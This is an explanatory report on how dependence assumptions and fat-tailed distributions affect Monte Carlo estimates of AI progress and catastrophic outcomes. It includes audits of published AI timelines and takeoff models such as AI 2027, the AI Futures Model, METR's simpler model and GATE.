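# Dependence and fat tails in simulations of AI scenarios and catastrophic outcomes

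## What a scenario simulation does and the terms needed to judge one

A Monte Carlo simulation is a method of calculating with uncertain quantities. An analyst describes each quantity by a probability distribution, a computer draws a random value from each distribution, and a set of equations turns those values into an outcome. The computer repeats this thousands or millions of times, and the share of runs that end in a given outcome is the estimate of its probability. The method dates from the 1940s, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997). An analyst can use it to put AI progress, economic shocks and catastrophe into one model and see how often they coincide in the simulated runs.

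Few runs of such a model end in catastrophe. How few depends largely on two assumptions: how strongly the uncertain quantities move together, and how quickly probability falls as values become more extreme. If either assumption is wrong, the model can look sensible in every ordinary run and still misstate the worst outcomes by a factor of ten or more.

### From random draws to a probability

Building a scenario simulation starts with choosing the drivers. A driver is an uncertain quantity that the simulation draws at random, such as the speed of AI progress or the size of a market fall. It can also be an event that may or may not happen. SKB, the Swedish nuclear waste company, describes future events and parameter values within the same probabilistic framework.

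Each driver then needs a marginal distribution, which gives the probabilities of its values considered apart from the other drivers. *What is Monte Carlo simulation?*, a guide from the risk-analysis software company Vose Software, explains how a computer draws values from a distribution. Every distribution has a cumulative curve, which gives the probability that the driver falls at or below each value. The computer picks a number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely, and finds the value at which the curve reaches that number. In the guide's example, picking 0.53 gives a value of 15.9. Picking 0.999 would give a value far out in the tail, which the driver exceeds only about once in a thousand draws.

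Each run needs a value for every driver, so the analyst also has to decide how the draws relate to one another. If the computer draws each driver's value without regard to the others, the drivers are independent. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, noted that independence was the default in most software packages of the time. An analyst who wants the drivers to move together has to specify that in the model. Either choice produces a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of the drivers' values.

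The equations turn each combination into an outcome, such as lost output or deaths, and the analyst counts the runs in which the outcome passes a threshold. If 100 runs out of 100,000 end in catastrophe, the estimate is 0.1%, with a standard error of about 0.01 percentage points from random sampling. More runs shrink that error but don't correct a mistaken assumption, and Ferson warns that the true risk can be decidedly higher than the simulated one "even with infinitely many replications".

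### Where the error enters

A simulation can be wrong in a marginal distribution, in the dependence between drivers, or in its equations. A marginal is faulty if, for example, it implies that a 60% market fall practically never happens. The dependence is wrong if an analyst draws the speed of AI progress and the quality of safeguards independently when a race between developers would affect both, even if each marginal is perfect. The equations are wrong if they convert the drivers into damage by a formula that holds only under normal conditions. These faults need different repairs. For example, an analyst cannot learn how market falls relate to AI progress from better data on market falls alone.

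Ferson gives an example in which the marginals are not in dispute. He multiplies two lognormal quantities (their logarithms follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution), one with a median of 2 and the other with a median of 5, and asks how often the product exceeds 14. A simulation with independent draws gives 6.5%. Strong positive dependence could double that figure. If the dependence is unknown, the marginals only narrow the probability to between zero and 25%.

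Averages are much less sensitive to dependence than tail probabilities are. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, add two normal quantities with means of 10 and 5 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. The mean of the sum is 15 whether or not the two are correlated, but a correlation of 0.5 raises the variance from 5 to 7. This roughly doubles the chance that the sum passes 20, from 1.3% to 2.9%, and multiplies the chance that it passes 25 by about twenty, from about 4 in a million to about 79 in a million.

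Dependence and the tails of the marginals deserve the most suspicion in an estimate of catastrophe. EPA tells its assessors to take particular care with dependence when they are interested in the high end of the results, and adds that analysts typically have the least information about the tails of their inputs. Bad equations can also ruin an estimate, but they often distort ordinary runs too, which the analyst can check against experience. A tail that is too thin or a missing dependence between extremes may leave those runs almost unchanged.

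### Dependence is more than correlation

Two drivers are dependent if knowing the value of one changes the probabilities for the other. Correlation is one measure of dependence. The usual version, Pearson's, divides the covariance of the two drivers by the product of their standard deviations and gives a number between −1 and 1. It measures how closely the drivers follow a straight line, so it can be zero even when they are related in some other way.

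Two variables can have zero correlation and still be dependent. Suppose AI progress has a 10% chance of being slow, an 80% chance of being normal and a 10% chance of being fast, scored as −1, 0 and 1. Suppose also that a severe economic shock always follows slow progress, because investors had bet on more, and fast progress, because firms shed workers too quickly, but never follows normal progress. The correlation between progress and shock is exactly zero because the slow and fast cases cancel out, yet the speed of progress completely determines whether the shock occurs. An analyst who mistook zero correlation for independence would multiply the 10% chance of fast progress by the 20% chance of a shock and get a 2% chance of both, when the correct figure is 10%.

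The problem also arises without such a contrived pattern. Ferson and colleagues consider two uncorrelated quantities, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25. If the quantities are independent, their sum is below 14 about 12% of the time. If they are only required to be uncorrelated, that probability can be anything from zero to about 40%.

A positive correlation also does not determine how often extreme outcomes occur together. The table below shows two joint distributions for a pair of drivers, each of which can turn out good, ordinary or bad.

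| Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Distribution A | Distribution B |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 10% | 0% |
| good | ordinary | 0% | 10% |
| ordinary | good | 0% | 10% |
| ordinary | ordinary | 70% | 70% |
| ordinary | bad | 10% | 0% |
| bad | ordinary | 10% | 0% |
| bad | bad | 0% | 10% |

In both distributions, each driver is good 10% of the time, ordinary 80% and bad 10%. With scores of 1, 0 and −1, the correlation between the drivers is 0.5 in both. The probability that both drivers go bad together is zero under A and 10% under B, where neither ever goes bad alone. For a catastrophe that requires both to go bad, only this probability matters, and someone who knew both marginals and the correlation exactly still could not work it out.

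Correlation adequately summarizes dependence for elliptical distributions, a family that includes the multivariate normal, and for events of moderate size. In other cases, relying on it can lead to a severe underestimate of risk. Malevergne and Sornette (2001) make this point in *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, citing work by Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann.

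### Copulas

What the analyst needs in place of a single number is a copula, the function that joins given marginal distributions into a joint distribution. Sklar's theorem, proved in 1959, establishes that every joint distribution splits into its marginals and a copula. For two drivers it reads

F(x, y) = C(F1(x), F2(y)).

Here F(x, y) is the probability that driver 1 is at most x and driver 2 is at most y. F1 and F2 are the cumulative curves of the two marginals, so they convert x and y into percentiles. The copula C takes the two percentiles and returns the joint probability. If the marginals are continuous, a given joint distribution has only one copula.

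If two drivers are independent, their copula is the product of their percentiles, so the chance that both stay at or below their 90th percentiles is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The chance that both exceed them is 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.81 = 0.01, or 1%. With the same marginals but perfect positive dependence, the copula is the smaller of the two percentiles, 0.9, and the chance that both exceed them rises to 10%.

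Because the copula works on percentiles, it does not change when the analyst replaces a driver with its logarithm, although Pearson's correlation can change considerably. A copula can also be combined with any marginals. Malevergne and Sornette point out that one can pair fat-tailed marginals with a Gaussian copula (the copula of a multivariate normal distribution, determined by its correlations alone), or normal marginals with some other copula. An analyst can therefore hold the marginals fixed and try several kinds of dependence.

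Infinitely many copulas exist, and many of them share the same correlation. A program that takes only a correlation from its user has to select one of these copulas itself, and Ferson and colleagues object that the usual simulation methods do so without stating it. The Gaussian copula is a common choice, and it figured in the credit-rating failures that came to light in 2008.

### Tail dependence

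Tail dependence measures the part of a copula that matters most for joint disasters. Ask how likely driver 1 is to exceed its 90th percentile, given that driver 2 has exceeded its own. Then ask the same at the 99th percentile, the 99.9th and so on. The limit of these conditional probabilities is the coefficient of tail dependence:

λ = limit, as u approaches 1, of P(driver 1 is above its u-quantile, given that driver 2 is above its u-quantile).

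The u-quantile is the value that a driver stays at or below with probability u. If the tail dependence coefficient λ is 0.3, even the most extreme values of driver 2 come with an equally extreme value of driver 1 about 30% of the time. If the drivers are independent, λ is zero.

Malevergne and Sornette explain that drivers can have a λ of zero and still be dependent far into the tail. Suppose two drivers have a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. If one is in its worst 5%, the probability that the other is also in its worst 5% is about 24%. The figure is about 13% for the worst 1% and about 5% for the worst 0.1%. These probabilities fall towards zero as the threshold becomes more extreme, so λ is zero. Under independence they would be 5%, 1% and 0.1%, so the joint extreme is about five times as likely as under independence at the first level and more than fifty times as likely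 at the last. A model without tail dependence may still substantially understate the probability of joint extremes if the real drivers have a λ above zero.

### Thin and fat tails

The tail of a marginal distribution is its far end, where the extreme values lie. In a thin tail the probability of exceeding a threshold falls exponentially or faster as the threshold rises. The normal distribution has a thin tail. In a fat tail it falls roughly as a power of the threshold. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) gives the formula for a large threshold K:

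P(X > K) ≈ L × K^(−α).

L is a positive constant, and the power α is the tail index. The lower the index, the fatter the tail.

With a tail index of 1.5, doubling the threshold multiplies the probability of exceeding it by 2^(−1.5), or about 0.35. This ratio is the same anywhere in the tail. About 35% of the market falls, cost overruns or death tolls that pass a high threshold also pass twice that threshold, and about 35% of those pass four times the threshold. The next table compares this tail with others by showing the share of the exceedance probability that remains after the threshold doubles.

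| Tail | Threshold from 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (threshold in standard deviations) | 14% | 0.14% | 0.000000002% |
| Exponential (threshold in multiples of the mean) | 37% | 14% | 1.8% |
| Lognormal (median 1, standard deviation of the logarithm 1) | 49% | 34% | 23% |
| Fat, with tail index 1.5 | 35% | 35% | 35% |

Under the normal distribution, an event eight standard deviations from the mean practically never happens, however many runs the computer makes. The lognormal has a tail between thin and fat. In the table, its probability falls less than the fat tail's at the first doubling, about as much at the second and more at the third, so the two are hard to tell apart from moderate events alone. Estimating a tail from few observations is a separate problem.

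Fat tails also affect how severe an extreme event is when it occurs. If a quantity with a tail index α of 1.5 passes a high threshold, its average value is α/(α − 1), or three, times that threshold. For the normal distribution, this ratio approaches one as the threshold rises. Values beyond four standard deviations average only about 4.2 standard deviations. Two models can therefore produce catastrophes of different sizes at the same rate, and an analyst who only counts the runs beyond a threshold will miss the difference.

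*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) explains that a quantity with a power-law tail has some infinite moments, which are averages of the quantity's powers. At a tail index of 1.5, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, and at an index of 1 or less, the mean is infinite too. Pearson's correlation is undefined when a variance is infinite, because its formula divides by the standard deviations. A computer will still calculate a correlation from any finite set of draws, but there is no true value for that result to estimate.

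### The three-driver example

A model with only three drivers can show how much these choices matter. The drivers are fast AI progress, a severe economic shock and failed safeguards. Each has a 10% chance of occurring, and catastrophe follows if all three occur. The 10% figure is for easy arithmetic and is not a forecast. One can treat each driver as a yes-or-no event or as a continuous quantity, with the driver occurring when that quantity passes its 90th percentile.

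The probability of catastrophe is the chance of fast progress, times the chance of a shock given fast progress, times the chance that safeguards fail given both. The marginals supply only the first factor. An analyst who draws the drivers independently sets the other two at 10% as well, and so assumes that safeguards are no more likely to fail amid rapid AI progress and an economic crisis than without them. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one run in a thousand.

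## Finding where an AI model assumes independence or leaves events out

The one-in-a-thousand figure depends on a choice that takes one line of code and can't be seen in the results. Published models of AI progress contain many such choices. Some are stated openly, but others are in the sampling code, in a disclaimer above the forecast or in an equation that every run uses. Anyone who wants to use such a model to estimate catastrophic risk has to check all of these places.

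### An audit procedure

Start with an inventory of every quantity in the model. For each one, note whether the computer draws it at random, the analyst has fixed it, or an equation derives it from other quantities. A fixed quantity is a driver with no spread, and the analyst should have a reason for fixing it. Then take these steps:

1. Find the code that draws the random values and check whether anything links the draws. A correlation matrix, or one variable that feeds into several others, shows that the author has modeled some dependence.
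2. List every event that the model excludes by assumption, such as a war or a market crash.
3. Check how long each shock lasts. Some models draw a shock once per run, and others draw a new one for every simulated year.
4. Identify the equations and fixed numbers that all runs share. Replace them one at a time with a defensible alternative and see how far the answer moves.
5. Save the individual runs and count how often extreme values coincide.

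Saved runs also help when the code is hard to follow. The analyst can rank each driver's draws and correlate the ranks. With 10,000 runs, two independent drivers will show a rank correlation between about −0.02 and 0.02 in 95% of cases. A value near zero doesn't prove independence, so it also matters how often both drivers land in their worst tenth in the same run. If they are independent, this will happen in about 100 of the 10,000 runs.

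The assumption that two parameters are independent is most doubtful when they have a common source. One person may have guessed both from the same intuition or fitted both to the same data, or one condition in the world may affect both.

Excluding an event is a stronger assumption than independence. If the analyst in the three-driver example assumes that no severe economic shock occurs, the probability of catastrophe falls from one in a thousand to zero. Such a model can still give a useful forecast, but only for worlds where the excluded event doesn't happen.

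Shocks that a model draws independently each year tend to cancel out. Suppose a model draws the growth of AI spending this way, with an annual standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard deviation of the ten-year total is then about 32 points. If one draw instead applies to all ten years, it is 100 points. Real slumps and booms lie between these cases, because a bad year makes another bad year more likely. A model with independent annual draws will therefore produce too few long slumps, even if its distribution for a single year is right.

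An error in an equation that all the runs share shifts them together, so an analyst can't detect it from the spread between runs. Finding it requires changing the equation or comparing the model with something outside it.

### The AI 2027 forecast: correlated gaps and excluded disasters

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. For its timelines, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated in *Timelines Forecast* when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder", which they define as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

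Their more detailed method starts from the date when AI systems reach top human scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to close seven remaining gaps. For example, AI systems have to handle longer tasks and larger codebases, and work without automatic feedback. Lifland put the feedback gap at 6 months of progress at the 2024 rate, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 45 months. He put the gap in cost and speed at 6.9 months, with an interval from 1 to 48. The estimates for all the gaps except task length have lognormal distributions.

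Lifland and Jurkovic draw the gap sizes with a positive correlation, reasoning that if one capability is hard to achieve, the others probably are too. They don't give the size of the correlation in their description of the method.

The correlation widens the spread of the total without changing its mean, and the effect grows with the number of gaps because every pair adds to the variance. With seven gaps of equal standard deviation and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the standard deviation of the total is twice what it would be if the gaps were independent.

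The extra spread may be larger on one side of the distribution than the other. The next table sums just two of Lifland's gaps, feedback and cost-and-speed, under three kinds of dependence. The lower threshold is the sum of the lower ends of his two intervals, and the upper threshold is the sum of the upper ends. In the middle row, the logarithms of the gaps have a joint normal distribution.

| Dependence between the two gaps | Total below 1.8 months | Total above 93 months |
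|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2% | 10% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms | 5% | 10% |
| Perfect positive dependence | 10% | 10% |

The total is very short only if both gaps are short, so dependence makes a very short total five times as likely. Dependence hardly changes the probability of a total above 93 months, because a single long gap can make the total that long. It matters somewhat more for long totals when the model adds more gaps or the threshold is higher. Drawing the gaps independently would mainly have understated the probability of the fast scenarios that *AI 2027* is about.

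The reason the gaps are correlated also applies to the date when AI systems reach top scores on RE-Bench. If AI capabilities are harder to develop than expected, that date will probably be later too. An auditor should check whether the code links the date to the gaps or draws it separately.

Lifland and Jurkovic state in the first lines of the forecast that they assume no large-scale catastrophe (such as a solar flare, a pandemic or a nuclear war), no slowdown imposed by governments or AI companies, and no significant supply chain disruption. This is a reasonable way to isolate the technical question, and it makes every date conditional on none of these events happening. Suppose the model gives a 50% chance of a superhuman coder by some date, but there is a 20% chance that an excluded event happens first and cuts that probability to 10%. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or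 42%.

That correction fixes the date, but no run contains both rapid AI progress and a war, so the model can't show how often they coincide, whether a race between countries makes both more likely, or what happens to AI development after a supply shock. The forecasters also give "all-things-considered" estimates that allow for geopolitics and the economy. Lifland's median is 2030, two years later than in his gaps model, and Jurkovic's is 2028, one year later. These adjustments are judgments about the date and don't add runs that someone could search for combinations of disasters.

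### Errors that every run shares

A mistake in the *AI 2027* code shows how an error can escape a simulation's own measure of uncertainty. The model assumes that AI speeds up AI research more and more on the way to a superhuman coder, and it interpolates between the speed-up at the start and the speed-up at the end. In the example that Lifland and Jurkovic give, AI multiplies the pace of progress by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 at the end. Halfway there, the intended formula gives a multiplier of 1.87:

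1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^0.5 = 1.87.

The code instead computed

1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^0.5 = 3.06.

Every run used the wrong formula, so more runs would not have exposed the error. It changed the median date by about nine months.

Shared assumptions can do the same without being mistakes in the code. In a simpler version of the forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolate the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that a system can complete at a given success rate. Lifland gave a 45% probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all later doublings together take a finite time, and the horizon becomes infinite after

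4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

In these runs, the horizon passes any requirement within ten times the first doubling time, whether a superhuman coder needs a horizon of one month or 1,200 years, the two ends of Lifland's interval. The equation therefore removes most of the late dates from almost half of the runs, however wide the distribution for the required horizon is.

The first version fixed the 10% figure in every run. In May 2025, Lifland made the figure uncertain, made several other changes, and measured the effect of each change with 5,000 simulations. Making the figure uncertain moved the median by only one month. An auditor who had varied only the parameters would have missed the largest effect, which came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. That change moved the median by 13 months in the time-horizon version and by 8 months in the gaps version.

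A separate simulation covers what happens after a superhuman coder arrives. Jurkovic and Lifland note in *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations* that they didn't have time to include growth in training compute or uncertainty about how much AI speeds up research. The simulation's runs therefore can't differ in either respect.

### The AI Futures Model and its simplification

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced that forecast in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model. The new model follows the automation of coding, then of "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), and then how AI improves AI. In the model, each gain in AI capability speeds up further research.

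The model's developers specified correlations between the parameters that govern how quickly AI improves at coding and those that govern how quickly it improves at research taste. The equations create further dependence, because some parameters strengthen the effect of automation both before and after AI takes over coding. As a result, 35% of the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027 have a feedback from research taste at least as strong as *AI 2027* assumed, compared with about 17% of all runs.

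An auditor can therefore rule out full independence, but the modeled dependence may still be wrong. One of the developers has questioned whether early automation goes with a fast takeoff. If automation comes late, companies will have far more computing power by then, and progress could be extremely fast once it starts. On that argument, the correlation might have the opposite sign.

The change of model made the median date for full coding automation three to five years later, and the developers attributed more of the change in their view to remodeling than to new data. In a comparison that accounts for the full five years, about two came from a smaller effect of AI on research speed before full automation. Revised parameter estimates, slower growth of compute and staff, and the inclusion of computing power for experiments each added about one year. Lifland's original 80% interval for the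 gaps model ran past 2050, so it included the new median. But its width came from uncertain parameters inside one set of equations, so it did not measure how much a different set might change the answer.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight. METR, which evaluates AI capabilities, built the simpler model partly because the larger one was so sensitive to how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon becomes. Changing that assumption could move the predicted automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

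In the simpler model, the share of AI research that AI can automate rises with computing power and software efficiency, and greater automation speeds up further software improvement. METR draws all parameters independently from triangular distributions. The density of such a distribution rises in a straight line from the minimum value to a peak and then falls in a straight line to the maximum value, so no draw can lie outside that range. Quantities in the equations can still be dependent. For example, the separate returns to labor and compute are dependent because METR calculates both from the same two draws, one for the combined returns and one for labor's share of them.

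The independence assumption affects how often this model gives late dates. METR finds that automation after 2036 requires high values of two parameters together: how quickly software improvements become harder to find (0.3 to 1) and how slowly better AI leads to more automation (1.5 to 4.2). If both triangular distributions peak in the middle of their ranges, the first parameter exceeds 0.9 in about 4% of runs and the second exceeds 3.6 in about 10%. Both are that high in only 0.4% of runs if the draws are independent, but in 4% if the parameters move together perfectly.

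The parameters could plausibly move together, because if current measures overstate how capable AI systems are, both further improvement and practical automation could prove harder than expected. The ranges also keep the first parameter at or below 1 in every run, whatever the correlation.

Some important inputs don't vary between runs. Until 2029, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and the research workforce doubles every year in every run, so no run can include a financial crash that cuts spending on chips in 2028. METR also notes that neither this model nor the AI Futures Model tracks effects on the wider economy that feed back into AI progress.

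### A forecast overtaken within three months

The 2026 updates to the AI Futures Model moved its dates earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder milestone is the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

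In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two alternatives to the time-horizon method for setting the level of capability an automated coder needs. One uses how much AI speeds up software engineers, and the other uses AI companies' revenue. They called the time-horizon method's weaknesses "huge" because it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The dates moved only slightly this time. Agreement between methods with different inputs is better evidence than a narrow spread within one method, but all three still set the same quantity in the same larger model.

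The largest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%.

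All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development significantly. At that point, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Kokotajlo, who previously expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

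The forecasters treat the result as evidence that their model was wrong, although events with a probability below 4% sometimes happen and METR's estimate is itself uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters considered changing the parameters and changing the equations, but reached no strong conclusion. The miss alone doesn't show whether one parameter's marginal distribution had too thin a tail, several parameters should have moved together more strongly, or the equations were wrong in every run.

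Dependence also affects how a model's forecast changes after such a surprise. In one of their methods, Lifland and colleagues keep only the runs that match the new estimate. The remaining runs give a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, while a simple extrapolation of research taste gives July or September. One reason is that runs with a speed-up of 1.7 usually also have a high level of research taste, so selecting for the speed-up also selects for research taste. If the assumed dependence is wrong, the updated forecast will be wrong too. The selection also leaves few runs, since fewer than 400 out of 10,000 from the most aggressive version would have a speed-up of 1.7 or more.

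### GATE: economic feedback without a crash

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes the economic feedback that the timelines models leave out. It is an integrated assessment model, which combines models of separate systems, here AI development and the economy. Investment in chips and research increases the computing power and efficiency of AI. Better AI automates more tasks, automation raises economic output, and part of that output pays for further investment in AI. This loop makes AI progress and economic growth depend on each other even when every parameter is fixed.

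The model also includes forces that slow the loop. Building new capacity quickly costs more, energy can limit computing, and tasks that AI cannot yet do can hold back the whole economy. The model offers two extreme cases for workers whose tasks AI takes over, who either all move smoothly to other tasks or leave the labor force permanently.

A user of *GATE* sets the parameters, and the program finds the path of saving and investment that a benevolent planner would choose to maximize the value of consumption over time. In the standard version the planner has perfect foresight, which leaves little room for a financial crash. Such a planner does not build data centers in the mistaken hope of high returns, and cannot panic or default on a loan. *GATE* uses a planner partly to avoid arbitrary choices about market structure, but a crash depends on that structure, specifically on who owes money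 to whom and who has to sell when prices fall.

An optional extension adds uncertainty about how much computing power automation requires. Investors start with beliefs about this and revise them as they observe results. Disappointing results could lower investment, which is the closest the model comes to an AI bust, but the drop would be a rational response to news, without forced sales or bank failures. None of the three main modules or two optional extensions generates wars, pandemics or AI disasters.

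GATE's equations link AI progress to growth, but they don't specify which parameter values are likely to occur together. Anyone who wants a probability distribution from the model has to decide that separately. For example, if automation needs more computing power than expected, research may also yield less. Drawing the two parameters independently would treat these setbacks as unrelated and run both through the same feedback loop.

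### Older models from Davidson and Epoch AI

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model is an earlier attempt to connect AI research with the economy. It divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and includes a parameter for how much more computing power AI needs to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. As AI automates more of this research, software and hardware improve faster. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence around 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, its median predictions are in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

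Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents an analysis with 10,000 samples of the model's parameters, and another with a more aggressive distribution for the computing power that training would require. The second analysis tests a change to one marginal distribution, but does not test whether a low training requirement tends to occur with, for example, fast hardware progress.

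With Davidson's beliefs as inputs, *Monte Carlo analysis* reports an 89% probability of full economic automation before 2100 and a 74% probability of a slow takeoff. A table gives quantiles for twelve dates and durations, including the time world output growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year. None of them records a recession, a market crash or a catastrophe.

These results do not show whether the sampling used rank correlations, because quantiles for separate milestones describe only the marginal distributions. To find out, an auditor needs the sampling code or the 10,000 individual draws. Running the rank-correlation test above on the draws would give a clear answer.

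Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size and training data, to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses normal distributions for four scaling parameters and a lognormal distribution for the amount of text a human judge needs to tell an AI's work from an expert's. The 80% interval for that amount is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, or pieces of words. None of these variables represents a financial crash or a catastrophe.

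The scaling parameters show why an auditor should look for numbers fitted to the same data. In the usual form of a scaling law, part of the prediction error is A / N^α, where N is the size of the AI model. Epoch AI gives A a mean of 306 and a standard deviation of 25, and α a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.05. When N is one billion, raising α by one standard deviation divides this term by 2.8. To match the same measured error, A would have to rise to about 860, which is 22 standard deviations above its mean. The marginal distribution of A is therefore too narrow to offset the change in α, whatever correlation the analyst adds. The auditor would have to correct both the marginals and the dependence, preferably by drawing pairs of A and α from the original fit.

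Newer models still commonly limit the values their simulations can draw. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses log-uniform distributions, which spread probability evenly over the logarithm of a parameter between two bounds and give zero probability to anything outside them, however wide the range. Its estimate for the returns to software research runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

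### No model of all three together

No model from 2025 or 2026 appears to simulate AI progress, the wider economy and catastrophe together. The timelines models simulate research and leave out most of the economy, and GATE simulates growth without financial crises. Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* estimates the probability of catastrophe by multiplying conditional probabilities. Researchers have combined copulas with Monte Carlo simulation to study the risk that AI adds to a workflow, a much smaller system than an economy.

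An analyst who needs AI dates, market falls and catastrophic outcomes in one simulation will have to join models or build a new one. The simplest way to join them is to take a distribution of dates from one source, the size of a market fall from another (an official scenario of an AI crash, for example) and a probability of catastrophe from a third. Unless the analyst adds a link, the simulation then treats the three as independent, even if each source handles dependence well internally. The sources may also make conflicting assumptions. For example, a date that assumes no war or supply disruption cannot be used unchanged in a run where one occurs.

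The table compares the audited models. "Not established" means that the published results described above do not settle the point.

| Model | Drivers | Dependence | Tails | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 timelines forecast (April 2025) | Capability gaps, date of top benchmark scores, speed-up from AI | Positive correlation between gaps | Lognormal for most gaps | Pandemic, war, deliberate slowdown, major supply disruption |
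| AI Futures Model (December 2025, updated in 2026) | 33 parameters in the original version, covering compute, coding and research taste | Correlations between some parameters, and feedback from automation to research | Below 4% for the speed-up estimated in November 2026 | Feedback from the wider economy, substantial deliberate slowdown |
| METR's simpler timelines model (February 2026) | Eight parameters for research returns and automation | Independent draws, with feedback in the equations | Triangular, with fixed ends | Feedback from the wider economy, a crash in compute spending, deliberate slowdown |
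| GATE (2025) | Parameters set by the user, with optional uncertainty about automation | Feedback between AI investment, automation and output | No random extremes in the standard version | Financial panic and default, war, pandemic, AI disaster |
| Full Takeoff Model | Training requirement and other parameters of AI research and the economy | Feedback from automation to research; rank correlations not established | Not established | No crash or catastrophe among the reported outcomes |
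| Direct Approach | Scaling parameters, amount of text a judge needs | Not established | Normal for scaling parameters, lognormal for text | No crash or catastrophe among the listed drivers |

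## Working out which way independence bends the result

An audit may show that a model draws its drivers independently when they probably tend to occur together. This can make the answer too low or too high, depending on the question. Independent draws understate the chance that several positively dependent drivers all occur, and overstate the chance that at least one of them does. Both errors can occur in the same set of runs.

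### "All" against "at least one"

In the three-driver example, fast AI progress, a severe economic shock and failed safeguards each have a 10% chance. The table shows the effect of joining them with a Gaussian copula that gives every pair the same correlation.

| Correlation | At least one occurs | At least two occur | All three occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 25.3% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
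| 0.5 | 21.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.8 | 17.2% | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Every row adds up to 30% because the three columns sum to the expected number of drivers that occur, which is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 whatever the dependence. Correlation keeps that number the same but concentrates the drivers in fewer runs, so more runs have none and more have two or three. At a correlation of 0.5, all three coincide almost 16 times as often as under independence, while the chance of at least one falls by a fifth.

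Assuming independence makes the model far too optimistic if a catastrophe requires all three drivers (the last column). It makes the model too pessimistic if each driver could cause a catastrophe alone (the first column), because the chance that none of the three occurs is 72.9% under independence and 78.2% at a correlation of 0.5.

Many models mix the two structures. Suppose catastrophe follows either from a severe economic shock or from fast progress combined with failed safeguards. Its probability is then 10.9% under independence and 11.7% at a correlation of 0.5. An analyst who checked only this total would conclude that dependence hardly matters, even though the worst runs, in which all three drivers occur, have become much more common. Repeating the check for every output that a decision relies on is safer.

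Negative dependence reverses these effects. A severe economic shock might cut spending on data centers and so make fast AI progress less likely. If that were the main link between the drivers, assuming independence would overstate the chance of all three occurring together. The analyst therefore needs a view on the sign of each link before its size. Without a view on either, the analyst can only put bounds on the answer.

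### The calculation with a shared factor

The figures for a correlation of 0.5 come from a short calculation. Give each driver a normally distributed score, and let the driver occur when its score passes 1.28, the 90th percentile. Build each score from a factor M that all the drivers share and a part E that belongs to one driver alone:

score = √0.5 × M + √0.5 × E.

M and the three E's are independent standard normal quantities, so the correlation between any two scores is 0.5. Once M has a known value m, only the separate parts remain random, and the drivers are independent. Each then occurs with probability

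p(m) = Φ((1/√0.5) × (√0.5 × m − 1.28)) = Φ(m − 1.81),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. The analyst can now multiply as if the drivers were independent, and afterwards average over M:

P(all three) = average of p(M)³ = 1.6%

P(at least one) = 1 − average of (1 − p(M))³ = 21.8%.

Cooke, Kousky and Joe (2010) use the same method in *Micro Correlations and Tail Dependence*, with any number of events and several kinds of copula. They call the shared factor a latent variable. The next table shows how the method works for the three drivers.

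| Shared factor M | Chance of each driver | All three | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2% | 0.0000015% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 3.5% | 0.004% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 20.8% | 0.9% | 50.4% |
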